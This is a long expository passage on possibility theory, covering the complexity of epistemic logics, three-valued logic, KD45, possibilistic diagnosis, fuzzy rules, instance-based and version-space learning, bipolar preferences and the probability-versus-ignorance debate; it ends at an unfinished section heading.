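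The set of possible states can no longer be shrunk once Δ is in the language, because Δ(p) = 1 requires every state in which p is true to remain. The conditions N(q) = 1 and Δ(p) = 1 are compatible only if q can be true and p entails q, so testing whether a formula is consistent now involves testing entailments. Dubois and colleagues prove that entailment becomes complete for the class Θ₂ᴾ, whose problems a program can solve quickly if it may submit one batch of questions of the form "can this formula be true?" to a solver that answers instantly. They trace the added difficulty to the interaction of N and Δ, since a logic with Δ alone would be no harder than one with N alone.

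Yet Δ adds no expressive power. Δ(garden) = 1 is short for a list of possibility statements, one for each state in which there is a garden. With two propositions, the list has two entries:

◇(garden ∧ pool) ∧ ◇(garden ∧ ¬pool).

With thirty propositions it has 2²⁹, or 536,870,912. Researchers measure complexity against the length of the input, and Δ makes the input much shorter without making the problem smaller.

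The other ways of describing ignorance cost more:

| Reasoning task | Difficulty of checking an entailment |
|---|---|
| GPL | coNP-complete |
| GPL with Δ | Θ₂ᴾ-complete |
| GPL, cautious conclusions | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| GPL with Δ restricted to topics | Π₃ᴾ-complete |
| GPL with Δ restricted to topics, cautious conclusions | Π₄ᴾ-complete |

The subscripts in the last three rows count alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". Topics give three layers, because a formula is consistent if *there is* an epistemic state such that, *for every* permitted way of settling the topic, *there is* a way of settling everything else that the agent has left open. Levesque's logic is on the second level, since Rosati proves that testing a propositional formula for consistency is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, the mirror image of Π₂ᴾ. These are all worst cases. For plain GPL, Dubois and colleagues translate formulas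 into ordinary satisfiability problems, which existing solvers can handle.

### Kleene's third truth value

An older way to handle missing information adds a third truth value to the usual two. In Stephen Kleene's logic, the values are 1 for true, 0 for false and 1/2, which many users read as "unknown". "Not" subtracts the value from 1, "and" takes the minimum and "or" takes the maximum. If it is unknown whether a coin shows tails, "tails or not tails" gets max(1/2, 1/2) = 1/2, even though it must be true.

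Banerjee, Dubois and Godo argue in *Possibilistic vs. Relational Semantics for Logics of Incomplete Information* that it is a confusion to treat "unknown" as a truth value, because true and false are properties of a proposition, while "unknown" describes somebody's state of knowledge. MEL keeps the two apart, and Dubois and Prade use it to translate Kleene's formulas. Asserting a simple proposition a becomes □a, and asserting "a or b" becomes □a ∨ □b. Asserting "tails or not tails" therefore means that the agent knows how the coin landed, which is why it isn't always true.

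Kleene's logic can thus express the observer's knowledge in the coin example. But it cannot express □(a ∨ b), the agent's certainty that at least one of a and b holds, though not necessarily which. For example, □(garden ∨ pool) allows seven epistemic states, while □garden ∨ □pool allows only five. In the other two, {G, P} and {GP, G, P}, the agent knows that the house has a garden or a pool but not which. An observer also cannot say in Kleene's logic that the agent is ignorant, because the translation never puts "not" in front of □.

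The translation also distinguishes three versions of "if p then q" from three-valued logic. According to Dubois, Kleene's corresponds to □¬p ∨ □q, David Nelson's to □p → □q, and Jan Łukasiewicz's to Nelson's together with □¬q → □¬p. Kleene's is stronger than □(p → q), the claim that the agent is certain of the implication, because it requires the agent to be certain of "not p" or certain of q. The other two are weaker than □(p → q), because an agent who knows nothing satisfies them.

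### Beliefs about beliefs

*KD45*, the standard modal logic of belief, has a richer language than MEL. Its formulas can combine statements about the world with statements about beliefs, and □ can occur inside □. Besides K and D, KD45 has two axioms of introspection: if an agent believes p, it believes that it believes p (axiom 4), and if it does not believe p, it believes that it does not (axiom 5). MEL cannot express these axioms. It assumes instead that the agent can always tell whether it believes p, believes "not p" or is ignorant about p.

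For a single agent, MEL's more restricted language loses little. Banerjee and colleagues prove that KD45 and MEL have the same theorems among the formulas that both can express. They also extend MEL to MEL+, which allows plain propositions, so an observer can write tails ∧ □¬tails when the coin shows tails but the agent believes it does not. Every KD45 formula with nested beliefs is equivalent to one without nesting, which MEL+ can express.

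The models differ more than the theorems do. In KD45, an *accessibility relation* links each possible world to the worlds that the agent considers possible there, so what the agent believes depends on which world is actual. Banerjee and colleagues find this hard to justify for an observer describing someone else, because whether a person knows how a coin landed does not normally depend on how it landed. Defenders of the relation can make the dependence harmless by including the agent's state of mind in the description of each world, but this complicates the model without changing the conclusions.

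With several agents, nested formulas are no longer always equivalent to unnested ones. *Mathematical Foundations for Joining Only Knowing and Common Knowledge* gives the example of a driver who concludes that it is safe to continue because the other driver also knows the traffic regulations. MEL can handle this if the first driver is the observer and the other driver is the agent. But suppose the other driver hesitates because she is unsure whether he has seen her. To predict what she will do, he has to reason about her beliefs about his beliefs, which MEL cannot express. KD45 with one □ for each driver can express them, but only with nested formulas.

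MEL is therefore too weak for games, negotiations and traffic, where agents reason about each other. This matters much less for a program that tracks what a witness or user has disclosed, because the program needs only one level of reasoning about knowledge.

A modeller can add another level by enlarging the states. For the coin, each state can combine the result with the epistemic state of the agent who looked, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 states. A second agent's epistemic state is then a set of these states, so MEL can express what the second agent believes about the first. The next level needs 2 × (2⁶ − 1) = 126 states, and the one after that about 1.7 × 10³⁸. No such level can express *common knowledge*, where everybody knows p, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

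Only knowing is also harder to define when there are several agents. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) describes the idea as attractive because, if Alice knows everything Bob knows, she can work out what he will conclude by default and use this to cooperate with him or plan against him. For one agent, "knows no more than p" refers to all the worlds the agent has not ruled out, and a world just assigns true or false to each proposition. For Alice, a conceivable situation also includes what Bob believes, both about the world and about her. Halpern and Lakemeyer found faults in their own earlier attempts to define the full range of such situations. Their later axioms have the properties they wanted, but they concede that the matching semantics is "not as natural as we might like".

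## Diagnosis, rules, learning from examples, and preferences

A doctor who reads 39 °C on a thermometer wants to know what caused the fever. Medical knowledge usually goes from causes to effects, and it has gaps. Doctors have documented some temperatures in flu patients, can exclude others, and have no firm view about the rest. The temperatures that flu can cause therefore form an ill-known range, like the feasible house prices. Benferhat and colleagues describe such knowledge with two distributions for each cause, δ for the effects the cause can certainly have and π for the effects doctors have not excluded. From here on, Δ is again the minimum of δ over a set, so it measures support.

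### Diagnosis

Suppose flu can certainly cause fevers of 38.5 to 39.5 degrees, and doctors exclude flu only below 38 and above 40.5. Then δ is 1 from 38.5 to 39.5, π is 1 from 38 to 40.5, and each is 0 outside its range.

Benferhat and colleagues compare a cause with an observation O using two indices. O(u) is the degree to which the observation allows the value u.

- The *consistency* of the cause is the maximum over u of min(O(u), π(u)). It measures how far at least one value that fits the observation is an effect that remains open.
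- The *relevance* of the cause is the minimum over u of O(u) → δ(u), where the arrow stands for "if ... then" between degrees. It measures how far every value that fits the observation is a sure effect.

When the observation is a plain set of values O, consistency is Π(O) and relevance is Δ(O). For an exact temperature reading, they are π and δ at that temperature. The table lists both indices, consistency first, for flu and three rival causes, using invented figures.

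| Cause | Sure effects | Not excluded | 39 | 40.2 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 38.5 to 39.5 | 38 to 40.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| cold | 37 to 38 | 36.5 to 39.2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| heatstroke | 40.5 to 41.5 | 40 to 43 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| unstudied infection | none | all | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Consistency alone excludes heatstroke at 39 degrees but leaves the other three causes tied. Relevance then ranks flu first, because flu is the only one known to produce that temperature. At 40.2, flu, heatstroke and the unstudied infection tie, and the doctor needs another symptom to separate them. At 41, the doctor can exclude flu, and heatstroke ranks first. The unstudied infection is never excluded and never ranks first alone, which is reasonable because nobody knows anything about it.

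The two temperature ranges for flu differ because doctors don't know exactly which temperatures it can cause. If they did, the ranges would be the same, and so would the two indices for any exact reading.

A less precise thermometer makes it easier for a cause to be consistent with the reading and harder for it to be relevant. If a thermometer with an error of 0.3 degrees shows 39.4, the true temperature lies between 39.1 and 39.7. Flu is still consistent with the reading, but its relevance is 0 because 39.7 is not a sure effect of flu.

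The choice of implication (→) matters when the degrees are graded. Benferhat and colleagues suggest the Gödel implication, which gives x → y the value 1 if x is at most y, and the value y otherwise. Suppose a reading allows 39.4 fully and 39.7 to degree 0.5, while flu's δ is 1 at 39.4 and 0.6 at 39.7. The relevance is 1 because δ at each value is at least the degree to which the reading allows that value. If the reading allowed 39.7 to degree 0.8, the relevance would fall to 0.6.

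Both indices start from the cause and ask about the effect, but the doctor wants to go from the effect to the cause. Benferhat and colleagues justify the reversal with a counterpart of Bayes's rule. For Π, conditioning in either order gives the same joint degree:

min(Π(reading | cause), Π(cause)) = min(Π(cause | reading), Π(reading)).

If the doctor has no prior view, Π(cause) = 1. If the reading is also fully possible in at least one of the two cases, with the cause or without it, Π(reading) = 1. The equation then reduces to Π(reading | cause) = Π(cause | reading). The same argument works for Δ, with the maximum in place of the minimum and 0 in place of 1. It assumes that the reading has guaranteed possibility 0 in at least one of the two cases.

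Both assumptions can be wrong. Many infections produce a fever of 39, so such a reading may well have support without flu. Doctors also usually have a prior view, because they know that colds are common and heatstroke is rare in January. The indices ignore how common a cause is, so they are better suited to a doctor who wants a list of candidates to check than to one who has to choose a single diagnosis.

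### Rules that restrict and rules that report

The rule "if a patient has flu, the fever is between 38.5 and 40" can mean that other temperatures are impossible, or that every temperature in the range occurs. Many rules of the form "if X is A, then Y is B" are ambiguous in this way. Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, call a rule *implicative* if it excludes values of Y outside B, and *conjunctive* if it guarantees that the values in B are possible.

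Their example is the price of one-room flats in a big city. An expert salesman supplies implicative rules with vague ranges. One rule says that if a flat is about 15 to 20 minutes from the university, its price is about 35,000 to 60,000 dollars. The range "about 15 to 20" has degree 1 from 15 to 20 minutes and falls to 0 at 12 and 23. The price range falls to 0 at 30,000 and 65,000. Another rule adds that if the flat is also about 23 to 30 minutes from the town centre, the price is about 35,000 to 50,000, falling to 0 at 30,000 and 55,000.

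A database of recent sales contains four flats of 29 to 35 square metres, 13 to 20 minutes from the university, which sold for 43,000, 45,000, 47,000 and 52,000 dollars. Ughetto and colleagues summarise these sales in a conjunctive rule. For flats of about that size and location, the rule supports prices of about 43,000 to 50,000 dollars, with support falling to 0 at 40,000 and 55,000.

All these rules apply fully to a flat of 31 square metres, 18 minutes from the university and 25 minutes from the centre. To show what another conjunctive rule would do, suppose further sales of similar flats support prices of about 36,000 to 39,000, with support falling to 0 at 34,000 and 42,000. The table shows the degrees for five prices.

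| Price (thousands of dollars) | 33 | 38 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π from the university rule | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| π after adding the centre rule | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| δ from the four sales | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| δ after adding the further sales | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The added implicative rule excludes a price of 58,000, which was fully open before. The added conjunctive rule gives full support to 38,000, which had none. Implicative rules combine by the minimum and conjunctive rules by the maximum, so adding implicative rules narrows the range of prices that remain open, while adding conjunctive rules widens the range that has support.

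A rule that does not apply adds no information. For a flat that is 40 minutes from the university, the salesman's rules assign π = 1 to every price and the sales rule assigns δ = 0 to every price, so they leave the results of any other rules unchanged.

Ughetto and colleagues conclude from the university rule and the four sales that the owner can be sure of selling between 43,000 and 50,000 dollars, may get between 55,000 and 60,000, and cannot expect more than 65,000. An owner in a hurry can ask 35,000 to 40,000. "Sure" is too strong, because the four sales are evidence that similar flats can fetch such prices, but a particular flat with a damp wall may not.

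In the example, another of the salesman's rules conflicts with the sales. It restricts the price of flats about 10 to 20 minutes from the centre to about 45,000 to 55,000 dollars, with possibility falling to 0 at 40,000 and 60,000. For a flat 15 minutes from the centre, this rule gives 43,000 a possibility of 0.6, while the sales give it a support of 1. The database does not record how far the four flats were from the centre, so the sales rule supports their prices at every distance. The flat that sold for 43,000 may have been half an hour away. Recording the distance would probably resolve the conflict better than giving priority to the rule or to the sales.

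Conflicts between conjunctive and implicative rules are easy to find. Ughetto and colleagues show that a set of conjunctive rules is coherent with a set of implicative rules if and only if each conjunctive rule is coherent with each implicative rule, and that two rules whose conditions do not overlap never conflict.

#### Partly satisfied conditions

Each type of rule has two subtypes, which differ in what happens when the condition holds only partly. A flat 13.5 minutes from the university satisfies "about 15 to 20 minutes" to degree 0.5. Ughetto and colleagues' definitions then give these answers, with the university rule as the implicative rule and the sales rule as the conjunctive one:

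| Subtype | Typical statement | Answer at degree 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| certainty rule (implicative) | the bigger and more orange a vegetable, the more certainly it is a pumpkin | every price has π of at least 0.5 |
| gradual rule (implicative) | the redder the tomato, the riper it is | the fully possible range widens to 32,500 to 62,500 |
| possibility rule (conjunctive) | the bigger a city, the more possible it is that its shops open in the evening | no price has δ above 0.5 |
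| antigradual rule (conjunctive) | the more experienced a manager, the more situations he can handle | only prices between 41,500 and 52,500 keep their support |

When its condition is met less fully, a certainty rule gives a less certain conclusion, while a gradual rule gives a less precise one. Which kind of rule is suitable depends on the content. A vegetable that is not quite big enough may not be a pumpkin, so the conclusion should become less certain. A driver who is only slightly too fast should brake slightly, so it is better to widen the range of recommended braking than to make the recommendation less certain.

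#### The order of calculation

Suppose the salesman's rules limit prices to between $45,000 and $55,000 for flats within 20 minutes of the centre, and to between $35,000 and $50,000 for flats farther away. A buyer who doesn't know the distance can't infer a price limit from either rule alone, because its condition may not hold. Together, the rules limit the price to between $35,000 and $55,000, since one of the conditions must hold. A program therefore has to combine implicative rules before applying them to an imprecise input. Conjunctive rules are more convenient because the program can apply them one at a time and collect the results.

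That convenience becomes a drawback when a specific rule refines a general one. If a general rule covers 35,000 to 60,000 and a specific rule covers 45,000 to 55,000, implicative rules give the narrower range, but conjunctive rules give the union, which is the general range, so the specific rule has no effect. *Practical use of fuzzy implicative gradual rules in knowledge representation* compares gradual rules with Mamdani's conjunctive rules in situations that include this one. Mamdani's rules are still widely used for simulating and controlling processes, where engineers fit them to data and seldom ask whether a rule permits values or restricts them.

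### Predicting from similar cases

Instead of using the rules, the salesman could look up flats like the one for sale. In *instance-based learning*, a program stores past cases and uses similar ones to predict a property of a new case, called its *label*, such as a diagnosis or a price. The best-known method, *k-nearest neighbours*, finds the k most similar stored cases and predicts their most common label.

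Hüllermeier, in *Possibilistic Instance-Based Learning*, treats each stored case as a report that supports similar labels for similar objects. The support for a label λ is

δ(λ) = the maximum over all stored cases of min(similarity of the case to the new object, similarity of its label to λ).

If a similar car sold for 10,500 dollars, the sale supports a price of 10,500 most strongly and a price of 10,700 almost as strongly. The same formula also works for categories. If different categories count as completely dissimilar, a case supports only its own label.

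Hüllermeier illustrates the difference from voting with an example in which one dark point has similarity 3/4 to the new point and three light points have similarities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Method | Dark | Light | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| single nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 | dark |
| vote of the four neighbours | 1/4 | 3/4 | light |
| support, maximum | 3/4 | 1/2 | dark |
| support, α + β − αβ | 3/4 | 13/16 | light |

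In the last row, evidence accumulates. Two cases that each give a support of 1/2 together give 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and the third light case raises this to 13/16. Each further equally similar case adds less than the one before. Hüllermeier finds this reasonable, because another example of a well-supported label is no surprise.

The maximum needs only a ranking of similarities, which is an advantage over a weighted vote. In a weighted vote, one patient who died after a treatment offsets two who survived if the patient who died is twice as similar to the present one. Hüllermeier asks what "twice as similar" could mean. A doctor can often judge which of two old cases is closer to the present one without being able to say how many times closer it is.

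#### Distant cases

Votes only compare the labels of the five nearest neighbours with one another, so if all five are dark, the vote is unanimous however far away they are. A program that reports votes as probabilities would present this as certainty. Support is measured for each label separately, by similarity to the stored cases. If no stored case is similar enough, δ is near 0 for every label, meaning there is hardly any evidence for any of them.

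Ignoring distant cases can also improve predictions. In an example from Hüllermeier, points lie at random between 0 and 1, and the label changes at 1/2. A program that always copies the label of a single stored case is right half the time. If it copies the label only when the new point is within 1/3 of the stored one, and otherwise tosses a coin, it is right two thirds of the time. The points are that close and share a label with probability 4/9. They are farther apart with probability 4/9, and the coin is then right half the time, which adds 2/9. Hüllermeier's own formula gives about 0.72, which is also higher than one half. Hüllermeier notes that a probabilistic method with a fixed neighbourhood can also ignore distant cases. Such a method has no answer when the neighbourhood is empty, because there are no frequencies to turn into probabilities.

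#### Frequent and merely existing cases

As with reports of sales, the maximum takes no account of how many similar cases there are. Suppose a hospital has records of a thousand patients just like the present one, of whom 990 recovered and ten died. Recovery and death both get full support. This is the right answer for a doctor who asks whether such patients can die, but it is useless for judging what will probably happen, where the vote is far better. As the number of cases grows, the support for every label that occurs at all among similar objects approaches 1. Accumulating the evidence instead of taking the maximum doesn't help in the long run, because the accumulated support also approaches 1.

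Hüllermeier replies that frequencies are informative only if the sample meets certain statistical assumptions. If the hospital files a record only when something unusual happens, the share of deaths in the archive is far too high, but the records still prove that both outcomes occur.

Cases can also count against a label. Hüllermeier adds an upper limit,

π(λ) = the minimum over all stored cases of max(1 − similarity of the case, similarity of its label to λ),

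so a very similar case with a very different label lowers the possibility of λ. A label that no case supports or opposes gets [0, 1], and a label that all the similar cases contradict gets [0, 0]. For the dark and light points, dark gets δ = 3/4 and π = 1/2, and light gets δ = 1/2 and π = 1/4. Both violate the coherence condition. Hüllermeier takes such a violation as a sign of ambiguity, since close neighbours disagree. It also shows what is doubtful about the upper limit. The limit assumes that similar objects must have similar labels, and wherever two categories overlap, that assumption is false.

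An annotator can also supply the upper limit directly. In *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026), each training example for a neural network has a possibility distribution over the classes instead of one correct class. For example, an annotator can express that the animal in a photograph could be a wolf or a husky but hardly a fox. If the network's probabilities violate the distribution's limits, the method finds the closest probabilities that respect them and uses these in the training objective. The distribution is negative information in the sense of π because it excludes classes to some degree but does not show that any of them has occurred.

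### Learning from examples and counterexamples

The goal of learning may be a general description instead of a prediction for one object. *Version-space learning* keeps track of every description in a given language that fits all the examples and counterexamples so far. It stores only the most specific and most general ones, because the rest lie between them.

Suppose a gardener wants to know at which whole-degree temperatures a type of seed germinates and assumes that these temperatures form an interval. Seeds germinated at 15 and 22 degrees and failed at 5 and 31. The lower end of the interval can be anything from 6 to 15 and the upper end anything from 22 to 30, so 10 × 9 = 90 intervals remain.

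| New result | Most specific interval | Most general interval | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| first four results | 15 to 22 | 6 to 30 | 90 |
| germinates at 25 | 15 to 25 | 6 to 30 | 60 |
| fails at 10 | 15 to 25 | 11 to 30 | 30 |

An example widens the most specific interval, and a counterexample narrows the most general one. Course notes from the University of Regina say that the method treats examples and counterexamples symmetrically and that the two boundaries may eventually meet in a single description. Until they do, the learner can answer yes, no or unknown. It concludes that seeds germinate at 18 degrees because all 30 intervals contain 18, and that they don't at 35 because none contains it. Only some of the intervals contain 28, so the data don't determine whether seeds germinate at that temperature.

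A learner that returns a single description cannot give the third answer. Eastern Michigan University's *Concept Learning* counts six descriptions that fit the training data in the textbook data set EnjoySport. The simpler algorithm FIND-S returns only the most specific of them. With FIND-S, the gardener would reject 28 degrees as firmly as 35.

*Bipolar version space learning* (Prade and Serrurier, 2008) connects this method with possibility theory. The two boundaries correspond to what is possible for sure and what nobody has excluded, and moving them already revises a pair of distributions. The correspondence is limited because the gardener has never tested 18 degrees, so a record of cases alone would not support it. The support comes from assuming that the temperatures form an interval. If the seed had two separate ranges, the confident answer for 18 could be wrong.

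Ordinary version spaces are also sensitive to errors. If somebody mistakenly records a failure at 20 degrees, no description is left, because any interval that contains 15 and 25 also contains 20. Prade and Serrurier extend the method to examples and counterexamples sorted into layers by reliability. If the record for 20 degrees belongs to a less reliable layer, the gardener can keep the 30 intervals that the reliable layer allows and see that all of them conflict with the doubtful record.

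The same method can learn what a person prefers. *Elicitation of Sugeno integrals* starts from cases that a person has rated, such as hotels with an overall mark and separate marks for price, location and comfort. A Sugeno integral is a formula that combines the separate marks using only their order. Each newly rated case changes the family of formulas that reproduce the ratings, much as a new example changes a version space.

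### What a person tolerates and what a person wants

Someone looking for a flat refuses the ground floor, wants a balcony and doesn't care about the colour of the kitchen. Refusals lower π and wishes raise δ. A third-floor flat without a balcony has π = 1 and δ = 0, the same degrees as price band 4. For house prices, these degrees reflected a lack of information, and a new report could have changed them. Here the information may be complete, and the degrees express indifference. *A bipolar possibilistic representation of knowledge and preferences and Its applications* describes this middle group of options, neither unacceptable nor really satisfactory, and suggests using the distinction in database queries. A search program would remove the ground-floor flats, then list the rest, starting with those that have a balcony. If a wish conflicts with a refusal, the refusal has priority, as constraints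 do when preferences are revised.

People rarely label their remarks as refusals or wishes. In *Characterization of Positive and Negative Information in Comparative Preference Representation*, Kaci considers this the main obstacle to using the distinction. Someone who says they prefer tea to coffee ranks breakfasts with tea and no coffee above breakfasts with coffee and no tea, but leaves open how to rank breakfasts with both drinks or neither.

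| Breakfast | As a refusal of coffee | As a wish for tea |
|---|---|---|
| tea, no coffee | high | high |
| both | high | low |
| neither | high | low |
| coffee, no tea | low | low |

If the remark is read as a refusal, it becomes a comparison of Π, and minimal specificity ranks everything as high as the comparison allows, whereas reading it as a wish makes it a comparison of Δ, and maximal specificity then ranks everything as low as the comparison allows.

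Kaci suggests choosing between the two readings by the conclusions the speaker would accept. If the speaker is expressing a wish, preferring "tea or juice" to coffee implies preferring tea to coffee and juice to coffee. This inference is invalid for refusals. Preferring a flat with both a garden and a garage to one by the motorway implies that a garden alone would be preferable, and a garage alone too, only if the speaker is expressing a refusal. Kaci proves that two sets of such principles characterise the two readings and that neither reading satisfies all the principles. An interviewer can therefore ask people which conclusions they accept instead of asking them to classify their own remarks, although people may accept inferences from both sets.

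### Why guaranteed possibility suits desires

Someone who wants to go to the cinema or to a restaurant should be content with either. Δ works this way, because Δ(A or B) is the lower of Δ(A) and Δ(B). A measure like Π would count the wish as strong if only one of the two outings appealed. Dubois and colleagues therefore interpret Δ(A) as the strength of the desire for A, with δ giving the pleasantness of each state. They give the example of Peter, who would like to go to the cinema and would also like to spend the evening with a friend. With invented degrees:

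| | with the friend | without the friend |
|---|---|---|
| cinema | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| no cinema | 0.5 | 0 |

Peter's desire for the cinema is 0.6, the lower value in its row, and his desire for the friend's company is 0.5. His desire for both together is 0.9. In general, the desire for two things together is at least as strong as the stronger of the two single desires, which makes sense when two pleasures add up.

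In this model δ = 0 means indifference, and Peter's π represents his beliefs, not what he would tolerate. His desires therefore do not have to satisfy the coherence condition, and he can wish for snow on a day when he is sure there will be none.

The resolution rule for reports also applies to desires. Suppose Peter wants to visit a museum on Saturday and then have dinner at a Japanese restaurant. Another plan he wants is to skip the museum and go to the sea on Sunday. Then he wants the dinner and the trip to the sea together at least as much as he wants the less desired of the two plans.

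### When a wish has exceptions

Because Δ takes the worst case, a desire to go to the cinema requires every evening there to be somewhat pleasant, even one when the projector breaks down. People do not mean this when they say they want to see a film. Dubois and colleagues therefore replace the condition Δ(A) > 0 with comparisons, as possibility theory does for rules such as "birds fly".

Their main case is someone who wants each of two things but not both. Suppose a guest wants cake and wants ice cream, but finds the two together too much. The guest prefers cake to no cake and ice cream to no ice cream. Given cake, the guest prefers no ice cream, and given ice cream, no cake. Write x for the desirability of both, y for cake only, z for ice cream only and t for neither. The four preferences become

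min(x, y) > min(z, t), min(x, z) > min(y, t), y > x, z > x.

Since y > x, the first condition reduces to x > min(z, t). Since z > x as well, t must be less than x. Maximal specificity then gives y = z > x > t = 0, so having just one dessert is best, having both is second best, and having neither is worst. Comparisons of Π could not express these preferences. The first two conditions would become max(x, y) > max(z, t) and max(x, z) > max(y, t). Because x is less than y and z, these would require both y > z and z > y, which is impossible.

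But the solution forces "both" above "neither", and for some wishes that is wrong. Someone with a headache may want either of two brands of the same painkiller, while taking both would be an overdose and worse than taking nothing. The comparisons of Δ contradict one another if δ is lower for "both" than for "neither". This person really wants one brand without the other, and writing the wishes that way gives "both" and "neither" δ = 0. π can then place "both" below "neither" by rejecting it, which no ranking of the wishes can do here. This requires someone to notice that the wish for one brand implicitly excluded the other.

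Dubois and colleagues also propose a way to draw conclusions from wishes that depend on circumstances. Suppose someone generally wants to go for a walk but prefers to stay in when it rains. Maximal specificity gives every walk the same positive degree, staying in when it rains a higher one (say 0.5 and 1), and staying in on a dry day 0. The method stores two formulas, [walk, 0.5] and [rain ∧ no walk, 1], and treats rain as a condition for using the second.

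- With no information about the weather, only [walk, 0.5] is active, and the person wants to walk.
- If it rains, [walk, 0.5] and [no walk, 1] are both active. Together they give [⊤, 0.5], so every state would be desirable to degree 0.5, which counts as a contradiction among desires. Only conclusions above 0.5 are safe, and the person wants to stay in.

The conclusions are as expected, but the ranking behind them is odd. It makes a rainy day indoors more desirable than a walk in the sun, although nobody who stated these wishes would hope for rain. The comparisons put a walk in the rain above a dry day indoors, but they leave open how a rainy day indoors compares with a walk in the sun. Maximal specificity puts the walk in the sun lower because it gives each state the lowest degree that the comparisons allow. The degrees can therefore guide a choice between walking and staying in once the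 weather is known, but they are not reliable for choosing between a rainy destination and a dry one. Dubois and colleagues describe the approach as preliminary and had no formal proof that their procedure always derives exactly the conditional desires that the ranking implies.

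## Whether a system that represents ignorance needs both notions

A system could use one probability distribution in place of π and δ, and most engineers would find that easier. Supporters of possibility theory argue that a single probability cannot represent ignorance. Even if they are right, their argument supports only the pair Π and N, or something like it, so δ needs a separate argument.

### The argument against a single probability

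In their crash course, Dubois and Prade object that probability cannot distinguish a lack of belief in a proposition from belief in its negation. For an agent who is ignorant about A, the objection rests on three premises:

1. The agent believes neither A nor "not A".
2. To believe neither is to give both of them degree 0.
3. The probabilities of A and "not A" always add up to 1.

It follows that the agent's degrees of belief are not probabilities. Premise 1 defines ignorance and premise 3 is a law of probability, so the dispute is about premise 2. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, take a degree of belief of 0 to mean that A is certainly false. They would give A and "not A" one half each and say that an agent believes a proposition only if its probability is high, for instance above 0.95, so the ignorant agent believes neither.

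Dubois and Prade prefer their own scale because they require that an agent who accepts both A and B also accept "A and B". Let g(A) be the agent's confidence in A, and suppose that the requirement holds wherever the agent sets the threshold for acceptance. If the threshold is the lower of g(A) and g(B), the agent accepts both A and B, and therefore "A and B", so g(A and B) must be at least that value. It cannot be higher, because a conjunction is never more credible than either part. So g(A and B) = min(g(A), g(B)), which is the law of necessity measures.

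Accepting whatever is probable enough violates the requirement. An agent who knows that exactly one of a hundred lottery tickets will win, each with the same chance, gives "this ticket will lose" a probability of 0.99. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent accepts this for every ticket but rejects the conjunction, which is certainly false. A necessity measure avoids this conflict, but it leaves the agent with no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose, because each ticket may win and so N("this ticket will lose") is 0. Yet someone who holds one ticket and doesn't book a cruise in the hope of winning seems to believe that the ticket will lose.

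Another drawback of giving one half to each side is that the same numbers describe a coin that the agent knows to be fair. Bayesians can separate the two cases with a distribution over distributions. If the agent knows nothing about the coin, it spreads probability evenly over every chance of heads from 0 to 1. If it knows the coin is fair, it puts all the probability on one half. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half either way, but after ten heads in a row it rises to 11/12 for the unknown coin and stays at one half for the fair one.

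Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, reply that adding a second layer of probabilities makes the picture more complex, and doubt that people can quantify their uncertainty about probabilities. This reply concedes that a Bayesian can represent the difference between ignorance and known even odds, and leaves in doubt whether anyone can supply the numbers. The second layer also needs an unknown chance to describe. A coin has one, but a house that has already sold for a definite price has one only as a member of some population of houses.

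### Subdividing the alternatives

A proof in the 1994 article is meant to show that no assignment of probabilities can represent ignorance without bias. Suppose an agent knows only that the price of a house is in band 3, 4 or 5. Six propositions are then unknown, three that name one band and three that name two. Dubois and Prade see no reason to consider any of them more plausible than another, so an unbiased representation should treat them alike. But the probability of "band 3 or 4" is the sum of the probabilities of the two bands, and it equals the probability of "band 3" only if band 4 has probability 0. By the same reasoning, every band would have probability 0, so the three could not add up to 1. Possibility theory gives all six propositions Π = 1 and N = 0.

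The proof requires too many tickets to be treated as equal. "Band 3 or 4" is true whenever "band 3" is, so an agent can tell without evidence that a ticket on "band 3 or 4" is never worse and may be better. Possibility theory gives both tickets the same degrees, so the agent would need some other rule to break the tie.

The subdivision problem is more serious because it concerns a single proposition. In his 1976 book on evidence theory, Glenn Shafer asked whether there is life near the star Sirius. Someone with no idea might assign probability one half to "life" and one half to "no life". But if the alternatives are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", equal probabilities give life one third, although the person has learned nothing about Sirius.

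The problem also arises with continuous quantities. Suppose flats in a town cost between 2,000 and 4,000 euros per square metre, so 100,000 euros buys between 25 and 50 square metres. An agent who spreads probability evenly over the prices gives probability one half to a price below 3,000 euros. This is the same event as an area above 33⅓ square metres, but an agent who spreads probability evenly over the areas gives it probability two thirds. A possibility distribution that gives every price degree 1 also gives every area degree 1.

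Bayesians can answer that probability theory does not require equal probabilities. Someone who gives life near Sirius a probability of 0.2 can keep that figure and divide the other 0.8 between "planets but no life" and "no planets", so the 0.2 does not change when the list of outcomes grows. This answer is consistent, but the 0.2 is now an opinion about Sirius, and the person supposedly had none. Norton, in an earlier article on ignorance and indifference, points out that equal probabilities are proper only if we know enough to identify the right way of dividing the outcomes, and then our ignorance is not complete. Probability 0 cannot represent ignorance either. An agent cannot give 0 to every outcome, because probabilities must add up to 1, and conditioning never raises a probability of 0.

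Some philosophers replace the single number with an interval. Rinard, in *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability*, shows that equal intervals also lead to incoherence, unless they have extreme endpoints. In the Sirius example, suppose "life", "no life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" all get the same interval, with lower end l. "No life" covers the last two, so its probability is at least 2l. But its lower end is l, so 2l cannot exceed l, and l must be 0. Since the lower end for "life" is also 0, the upper end for "no life" is 1. The only interval that can be assigned equally however the possibilities are subdivided is therefore 0 to 1, which is what possibility theory assigns when N = 0 and Π = 1.

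### What it takes to leave total ignorance

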